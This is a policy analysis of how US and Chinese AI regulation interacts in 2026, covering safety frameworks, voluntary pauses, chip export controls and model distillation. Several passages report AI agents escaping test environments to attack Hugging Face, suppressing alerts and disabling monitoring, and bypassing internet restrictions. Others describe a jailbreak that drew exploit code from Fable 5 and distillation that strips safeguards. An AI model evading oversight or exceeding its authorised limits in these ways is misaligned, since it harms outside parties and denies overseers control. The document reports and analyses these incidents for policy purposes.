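| Data-centre usage reports | Secret training runs | Yes, for data centres it controls | Partly, because runs can move abroad | Only with access to the chips or records |
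| Security standards | Theft of weights | Yes | Very little | Poorly |
| Tests and approval before release | Misuse by the public | Yes, for closed models sold there | Partly, because foreign open-weight models still spread | Partly, by testing released models |
| Private certification | Misuse by customers | Yes | Partly | Partly, if certifiers publish their findings |
| Checks by hosting platforms | Dangerous open-weight models | Only on platforms under its law | Largely, because foreign platforms can host the same files | Yes, by looking at what platforms offer |
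| Evaluators inside laboratories | Loss of control and hidden incidents | Yes | Partly, because a foreign accident can spread | Only if evaluators share their findings |
| Limits on internal use | Loss of control before release | Yes | Partly, for the same reason | Poorly |
| Limits on pace | Capabilities outrunning safety research | Yes | Largely, once the lead runs out | Poorly without inspections |

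The case for acting alone is clearest for security standards. They protect American model weights whatever China does about its own, so Washington doesn't need to know whether Chinese companies follow similar rules. Limits on the pace of AI development are the hardest to justify adopting alone, because they put a country at a greater disadvantage if the other doesn't adopt them, and neither government can easily tell whether the other has. An agreement with inspections would add the most here.

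### One dangerous model at each gate

Suppose the United States has adopted every measure in the table except limits on pace, and an American company plans to train a closed model with 3 × 10^26 calculations. The model will turn out to be able to break into well-defended computer networks on its own.

Before training, the company submits its safety case. Nobody knows yet how good the model will be at hacking, so the regulator approves the run on condition that the company tests partly trained versions and protects the weights. The data centre's usage reports match the declared run. The government now knows that the model is being developed, although these checks have not stopped anything.

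Halfway through training, the evaluators inside the company see a test version break out of a simulated network. They report it, and the company agrees not to use the model internally until it has better controls. If it refused, the Commerce Secretary could restrict internal use under the FRONTIER Act, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Skill at hacking might not justify that finding.

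The finished model then fails its cyber test. Because the company keeps the weights, the regulator has options other than full approval or a ban. It can let banks and software companies use the model to find flaws in their own systems, and limit the public to a restricted version.

AI companies faced release restrictions in 2026 without a law designed to impose them. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. MacCarthy calls this a de facto licensing regime. A law could achieve the same result with published standards and a right of appeal.

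Before the model goes on sale, a private certifier would check that the company can detect customers who misuse it. If hackers still got past the safeguards, the company could close their accounts or withdraw the model. Theft of the weights would remain a danger, because the company could not withdraw a stolen copy.

Suppose a Chinese company builds an equally capable model six months later and publishes the weights. Training took only 2 × 10^25 calculations, partly because the model learned from American models. No American regulator could have refused permission for the training run, and it was too small for Belfield's rules to cover, even if China had adopted them. Usage reports would have helped only if the company had rented chips from an American provider. China's existing tests would probably not reveal how well the model can hack.

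The American checks therefore begin after publication. Auditors download the model, remove its safeguards and confirm that it can break into networks. Hugging Face and American cloud providers refuse to host it, so most American companies never use it. But Chinese websites still offer it, and a criminal group that has downloaded a copy can keep it. The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes also does little for a developer that American victims would already struggle to sue.

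The American rules still give defenders six months to use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good one. The delay helps most with software that companies can update quickly, and less with old equipment in hospitals and power stations. If the model could help design a pathogen instead, six months would be very little time to prepare a vaccine.

Only a review in China before publication could have kept the open-weight model from spreading. The Chinese government could require such a review without a treaty. Its draft export controls would keep a model like this closed if the final rules cover published weights and officials enforce them. The government would have its own reason to enforce them, since criminals could use the model against Chinese banks and hospitals.

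## How AI companies have behaved under national rules

China has regulated generative AI since 2023, and California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. Companies' conduct under these rules provides some evidence of how they respond to testing, censorship and disclosure requirements. There is much less evidence of how they would respond to limits on training, because neither China nor the United States has imposed any.

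### China before and after the 2023 rules

When China's rules took effect in mid-2023, its best models were years behind the American ones, and Sheehan recalls that the gap looked likely to grow. The rules delayed some companies and drove others out of generative AI into industrial AI. But in early 2025, DeepSeek's success caused American technology shares to lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value, and by 2026 Chinese models were only about half a year behind.

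Chinese companies have advanced quickly under heavy rules, which supports Sheehan's argument that a country can regulate AI and still compete. But their progress doesn't show whether the rules slowed them down. Without the rules, they might have caught up completely with American companies, or they might be exactly where they are now.

To measure how much regulation has slowed Chinese AI progress, a researcher would need a similar country that did not regulate. The United States is the only other country with comparable companies, but it is a poor control because Chinese companies learn from American models. If about half of Chinese progress depends on those models, as IFP's estimate suggests, copying could have hidden a real slowdown caused by regulation.

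The rules also became easier to comply with while China was catching up. Regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022. Sheehan thinks years of such meetings made enforcement far more streamlined and reasonable. Regulators had also softened the 2023 measures before issuing them. Because China made much of its progress while the rules were growing lighter in practice, that progress is weaker evidence for heavy regulation than the text of the rules suggests.

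Other conditions also helped Chinese companies. Singer and Sheehan judge that American chip controls, which seemed to threaten the whole Chinese industry in late 2022, had a modest effect because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls. Censorship and regulation had also long shielded Chinese companies from their main Western competitors. A company that waited months for approval was therefore unlikely to lose its Chinese customers to ChatGPT, whereas an American company facing the same wait could lose customers to any rival that was not waiting.

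Changes in the gap between American and Chinese companies also support Sheehan's view that rules matter less than capital, researchers and computing power. By his account, American companies regained some of their advantage in the year to June 2026. China's testing rules were in force throughout, so they cannot easily explain why the gap first narrowed and then widened. Access to computing power and capital can better explain the widening.

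Still, the United States should be cautious about applying this lesson to itself. A company that is behind can use a delay to study the leader's latest model, but the leader has no better model to learn from. The comparison also leaves out the Chinese companies that gave up on generative AI. Their departure may not have affected China's best model, but it left fewer companies trying to build one.

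### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, so the law's effect depends on what they choose to promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers shortly before the law took effect. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

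All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. A promise to consider something is hard to break, so this wording gives a prosecutor little to enforce.

Stelling and colleagues assessed documents rather than conduct, and compared a young industry with much older ones, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. Lawmakers could require those practices, each of which at least one developer has already promised.

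The first public dispute over compliance came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability.

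OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. The attorney general could have challenged OpenAI's interpretation in court, but his office would not say whether it was investigating.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models, then ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped from their test environment. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

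The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53 but may offer stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for modest fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If either state wins, general law will have restrained a frontier developer more than the laws written for that purpose. But California sued four months after the attack, so litigation is a slow way to control a fast-moving technology.

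The attack also raises doubts about the confidential summaries of internal risks that developers send to California. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a company could understate these risks, because SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. It argues that companies have little incentive to do so, since regulators could later compare the summaries with what happened. But even an honest summary could be badly wrong if the company doesn't know what its models are doing. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. In October it disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

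### How safety promises changed

Companies have often weakened their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and checked whether each company's own explanation made the changes clear. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document.

Most developers explained their revisions, but the explanations did not clearly identify 64% of significant changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Companies were less open about changes that weakened a commitment, failing to identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For instance, Google DeepMind's old threshold for AI that speeds up research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement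 said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Elon Musk's xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

SB 53 requires a company to justify each material change to its framework, but the law has not obviously led companies to identify changes more clearly. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made a difference. The percentages are approximate because language models did much of the classification and only Zhu checked it independently.

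Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every significant change to the commitment, stating whether each change strengthens or weakens it. This would cost very little and would not slow development, so a state could adopt it whatever China did.

Anthropic made the most important revision in February 2026, when it issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in this revision, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one, and the rest were additions. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened the promises that did not depend on its rivals' actions. But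 it did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

SB 53 had been in force for less than two months and did not prevent any of this. The promise to pause may never have been legally binding in California, because Anthropic had written a separate document to comply with the law, announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). A company with two documents can put its boldest promises in the one that the state does not enforce. It can also move promises into the compliance document, as Zhu found Anthropic did with its commitments on security audits. Breaking those commitments could presumably lead to a fine.

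The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, with some citing their competitors. Between 2024 and 2026, these three companies and Anthropic also reversed bans on military uses of their models. The Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and its grades depend on the experts' judgement, but anyone can check the policy changes.

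Anthropic's new position resembles that of a country in the second payoff table above, which restrains itself only if it expects the other country to do the same. This can be reasonable, because a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company makes its restraint depend on the others, possibly none will pause. Domestic law could solve this problem among American companies, but not between them and Chinese ones.

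### Pauses that no law required

Companies have also stopped work voluntarily. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August 2026 until it had better security. It then announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI paused most work that let its most capable models use outside tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

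Anthropic also paused work, saying in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses count against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, because both companies stopped work without any guarantee that their rivals would do the same. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But most of the pauses were short, and two weeks is about 8% of a six-month lead.

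The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. An AI agent that attacks outsiders can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so fixing the problem is worth some delay even if no rival pauses. A company has less reason to delay a model that obeys its users but could help one of them make a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The pauses of 2026 are therefore better evidence that companies will fix their own failures than that they will hold back dangerous capabilities.

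By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but none had offered to go first. The Future of Life Institute observes that each made this conditional on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

The pauses also had some connection to the law. Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, the month of its broadest pause. It is impossible to say how much the prospect of a lawsuit influenced the company, but companies have a reason to be careful when a government can sue them over an accident.

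### Lobbying for and against rules

Some of the same companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence AI regulation. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise unlimited money for American elections). It raised over $100 million, more than a hundred times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. According to Transformer, it opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has also launched two super PACs, one for elections in California and one for elections in other states.

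Companies cited China as an argument against regulation long before ChatGPT. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if uses of AI such as facial recognition were restricted. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. The following year, the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements on Facebook and television about an AI race with China.

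OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It used competition with China to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules on training data. OpenAI wants all of these policies, so its argument deserves some suspicion, though it may still be right in a particular case. The competition argument is much stronger against a law that slows training than against one that requires a company to publish its safety plans, because publishing them would do little to reduce the US lead.

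Like opponents of regulation, Anthropic has warned about Chinese AI, but it did so to win support for chip export controls, which restrict its foreign competitors more than itself. The publication Transformer also reports this, although its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal framework. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but changed its position in August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked California to make companies monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. In September it also called for mandatory national rules.

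This change may help OpenAI against its competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune that the proposed rules could create a "moat" around established developers because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI made the same point when it opposed regulation in 2025, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also thinks stronger protections may be necessary, and his own company could profit from them. The advantage to established developers would be small if California kept the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53, since most new companies earn far less.

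Nvidia, which supplies most of the industry's advanced chips, has resisted a slowdown. Its head, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's proposal. He argued that developers should shut down unsafe experiments and that they already face enormous liability if their models do damage. A general slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

So far, companies have rarely had to accept rules they strongly opposed. CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest ones, which mirrored existing industry practice, had become law, while the strictest had failed. This helps explain why SB 53 has had so little effect, and it makes the law a poor test of how companies would react to a rule that seriously constrained them.

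Political pressure for stricter rules has grown since then. Attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in September, urging it to regulate large AI models immediately, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

### Relocation and withheld models

There is little sign that SB 53 has driven AI companies out of California. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper's figures for California's share of the national total conflict, implying either about 75% or about 90%. About half of the money went to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the law was written to regulate.

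But this is a weak test of leakage. SB 53 places little burden on companies, and leaving California would not necessarily free them from it, so they have almost no reason to move. A strict limit on training would give them a much stronger reason to leave.

Chinese companies that disliked the 2023 rules changed their products rather than moving abroad. The state also makes it harder for people to leave. Singer and Sheehan report that officials have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they would reveal sensitive information. American researchers can move abroad much more freely, so a strict rule might drive more AI development out of the United States than out of China.

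Companies have been more willing to withhold models from a market than to move to another country. As McBride and Thierer noted, many have declined to release models to European consumers. Withholding a model protects Europeans from some risks of using it but does not reduce the risks of building it, because the developer can still train it in America. The United States and China have more influence over their own developers, which cannot avoid a domestic rule on training by giving up foreign customers.

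Europe's experience also suggests that strict laws are not a reliable sign of safe companies. The EU has some of the world's most demanding AI rules, but France's Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. The index used evidence only up to June 2026, when companies were still preparing for some of the EU's deadlines.

Companies can respond very quickly to a direct government order. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic suspended access three days later, after the US government intervened on national security grounds. The company had not itself decided that the models were too dangerous to release. The government could evidently enforce a ban on release, at least against a company that kept its model weights private.

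### Safety policies and open release in China

None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a safety framework. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. Anthropic led with 2.66 and OpenAI scored 2.28. But xAI, the lowest-scoring American company in the index, scored 0.65, below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The index credits Z.ai with some precautions for models it uses internally, and Alibaba with saying more than its Chinese peers about how its models misbehave. It attributes much of the three companies' scores to Chinese regulation rather than their own efforts. It also includes a quotation that calls leaving safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

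That criticism depends partly on perspective, because a company whose government tests its models has less need to write its own rules, and an index based mainly on public documents favours companies that publish a lot. The Institute tried to correct for this by giving its experts a summary of Chinese regulation. The gap is still worrying, because China's tests do not cover dangerous capabilities or internal use. DeepSeek has no published framework, so outsiders do not know what it would do if it found that a new model could break into well-defended networks.

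Around the time DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those that companies from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve developers published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Singer and Sheehan suggest that Chinese companies may now hesitate to depart from what they think the Communist Party wants, since officials are watching them more closely. Changes to their safety policies are therefore more likely to come from the government than from the companies.

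*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the dangers listed in SB 53, including help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, closely match those in China's own AI Safety Governance Framework. Beijing could use its own list to require every leading developer to publish a plan for dealing with these dangers, and it would not need an agreement with the United States to do so.

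Such plans would matter especially in China because many of its best-known developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, publish model weights, which they cannot recall if a danger emerges. Publishing serves the government's aim of spreading AI through the economy, because provinces that could not each afford to train a frontier model can build local services on a free one. Private funding has also been scarce, with venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups falling by nearly half in the year to early 2025. Meanwhile, state-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. A developer that kept a model closed for safety reasons might lose some of this official support.

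## How each country's rules affect the other

Even without an agreement, each government's rules affect the other country's companies. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Each government discourages the use of the other country's models, and the US government wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American ones. Regulators can also borrow ideas from each other. Some of these effects make AI safer, while others mostly serve one side's commercial or military interests.

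### What chip controls forbid and allow

A seller needs an American licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are going to another country. The requirement dates from November 2023, and the Commerce Department confirmed in June 2026 that it still applied, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the US government has never approved sales of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips to China.

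The United States approved sales to China of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, which is two generations behind the company's newest. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began reviewing each one individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including that shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, and that chips passing through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

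Beijing turned away most of the chips that Washington had approved for sale. In July, a US Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China began to license some imports in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without Chinese permission to go further, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

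Nvidia's former head, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The events of 2026 only partly support him. Beijing kept favouring domestic chips after Washington relaxed its controls, so offering China more American chips does not necessarily make it depend on them. But Beijing might have cared less about self-sufficiency if the 2022 controls had not shown that Washington could cut off its supply.

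The controls can help American regulation by lengthening the lead. Under the earlier formula for how long a lead lasts, each extra month of lead would let the United States run at half speed for two more months if Chinese progress were independent, and for four more if half of it depended on American models. But the controls don't make American companies slow down, and may even speed them up, because chips that China does not get are available to other buyers. When Washington tightened its rules in November, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no loss because so many other customers were waiting, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, the controls change who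 builds frontier AI but not how much computing power goes into it.

### Rented and diverted chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them from a data centre abroad. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China, or in about 20 other restricted places, computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 10^15 calculations a second each, 750 chips would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 calculations, the threshold in the American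 state laws.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot easily split one large training run among several sites. It could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected data centres, which would be enough for experiments or for serving customers. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must also find out who owns the data centre's customers. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), if the data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence.

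Some buyers find ways around the controls. Since 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought many Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into companies suspected of diverting chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The reports mention no court ruling that confirms these suspicions. House Democrats are also asking whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

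Licences do not guarantee that officials know who will use the chips. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company the Commerce Department had approved to buy H200s. Reporters who visited its address near Beijing found an empty building. Corporate records linked its owners to an investment firm already under American restrictions. If Washington cannot reliably identify the buyers of a physical product, it would find it even harder to check from outside what Chinese developers were training.

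Chip controls also make it harder to talk about safety. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a safety protocol with China. Six months later, the Commerce Department released the new chip rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, and said that it had written the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without naming any. Because the Treasury was involved in both the protocol and the chip rule, Chinese officials have an obvious reason to suspect that American safety proposals are another way to hold China back.

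### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government applied the same export laws to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

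On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including Americans.

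Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

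Both grounds were open to challenge. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export if the user never received the software or its source code. Congress was considering a bill to extend the export laws to remote access, which suggests that the laws did not already cover it. A regulation about military intelligence in a few countries is also an odd basis for an order against all foreigners. Mayer Brown, however, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its fears. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

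Anthropic also disputed that the technique was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same exploit, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted its product back on sale. Still, the comparison is the right one, because blocking one model does little if attackers can get the same help from another. One of the models that passed Anthropic's test was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

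The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. He cited a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

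By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and more help in testing them. The order therefore improved safety somewhat, though the company had already been working with government testers.

The order was flawed as a safety measure because it restricted people by nationality. If the technique was dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. The order protected against Americans only because Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals, in case the government issues more such orders. If they do, a future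 suspension could leave a dangerous model available to every US citizen in the country.

### Moves against each other's models

China has never approved an American model for public use, and American companies officially refuse Chinese customers. But Chinese researchers and companies have used American models widely through intermediaries abroad, and Chinese authorities tolerated this. MacCarthy reports that by July 2026 the authorities had told Chinese users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws in the models allowed American surveillance.

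The Defense Department and other US agencies had banned Chinese models from government systems. Two House committees were investigating the models' risks, and the State Department had told its embassies to warn other governments about them. Some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban Chinese models from all government devices, citing the restrictions on TikTok as a precedent.

A government has good reason to keep a rival's software away from its secrets, even if the software is otherwise safe. But bans based on a model's country of origin are a poor defence against catastrophic misuse. A Defense Department ban on a model does not stop a terrorist from using it for help with a pathogen. Such bans also give developers no reason to make their models safer, because a safer Chinese model would still be banned. MacCarthy's plan to certify individual models would avoid this problem.

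### The campaign against distillation

Washington's complaints about copying grew through 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April memo. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named Chinese companies. Caixin Global (2026) lists six: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

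According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The volume of copying cannot support a claim that strong. Billions of tokens could be a large share of the specialised data for one skill, but they are a tiny share of the trillions that developers typically use in pre-training. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying, which is a weaker claim than that the government ordered it. China rejected the accusations the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

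Kratsios objected to distillation on commercial and safety grounds. It lets a foreign company sell a model that seems as good as an American one at a fraction of the cost. It also lets the company "deliberately strip security protocols" from the new model, according to the memo as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A model trained on another model's answers about biology or hacking does not automatically learn when to refuse. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone can use abilities that the American company had tried to keep behind safeguards.

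The proposed remedies would mostly punish those who copy models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April. The act would require the government to assess attempts to extract models and publish a list of those responsible, and it would allow sanctions against them. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that in setting chip policy the Commerce Department also consider how rented chips could support copying. The November 2026 rule restricts rented chips, although its stated purpose was to stop companies from evading the older chip controls.

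The two policies also make each other harder to enforce. Chan told a House committee in April that distillation is one way for Chinese laboratories to improve their models when they are short of compute. Chip controls therefore give these laboratories more reason to copy, while preventing copying makes smuggled chips more valuable to them.

Ending distillation might not give the United States more time to slow down. Suppose it is six months ahead and half of Chinese progress depends on its models. If the United States slowed to half speed, its lead would last 24 months by the earlier formula. Now suppose a crackdown doubles the lead to 12 months but leaves Chinese companies fully independent of American models. At half speed, the lead would again last 24 months, because slower American progress would no longer slow China. The stronger argument for a crackdown is that it would give defenders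 longer to prepare before a dangerous ability appears in a model that anyone can download.

### Open weights as a carrier of rules

An American company that downloads a Chinese open-weight model also gets the results of Chinese regulation. The developer probably trained the model to satisfy Beijing's censors, but did not have to test it for dangerous abilities. The American company can retrain the model to discuss Taiwan freely, but it will not know whether the model has dangerous abilities unless somebody tests for them.

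The American state laws do not fill this gap, because no released Chinese model had reached their compute threshold by late October 2026. The search company Perplexity and the legal services company Harvey use Chinese models, according to MacCarthy, and the state laws required no safety reports on those models.

China is better protected against American models than the United States is against Chinese ones, because China regulates the service, whereas the American states regulate the developer of the model. A Chinese company that offered the public a chatbot built on an American open-weight model would have to pass the same tests as any other provider of a generative AI service. An American rule for companies that deploy very capable models, whoever built them, would work more like China's.

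One country's limits on releasing open-weight models could also make the other safer. If Beijing adopts its draft export controls and uses them to keep its most dangerous models closed, Americans will be safer even if Washington does nothing. American companies would lose some cheap models, and Beijing would gain a way to cut off foreign users, much as Washington did in June. Any safety benefit would depend on whether officials refused licences because a model was dangerous or because it was valuable.

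### What regulators borrow from each other

The clearest sign of borrowing is that China's draft export list of October 2026 uses a threshold of 10^26 calculations, as American rules had done. Biden used that threshold in his 2023 order, and in January 2025 his administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained above it. King & Spalding notes that the rule exempted open-weight models. The Chinese ministries may have copied the threshold from American rules or simply chosen a round number that the whole field knew.

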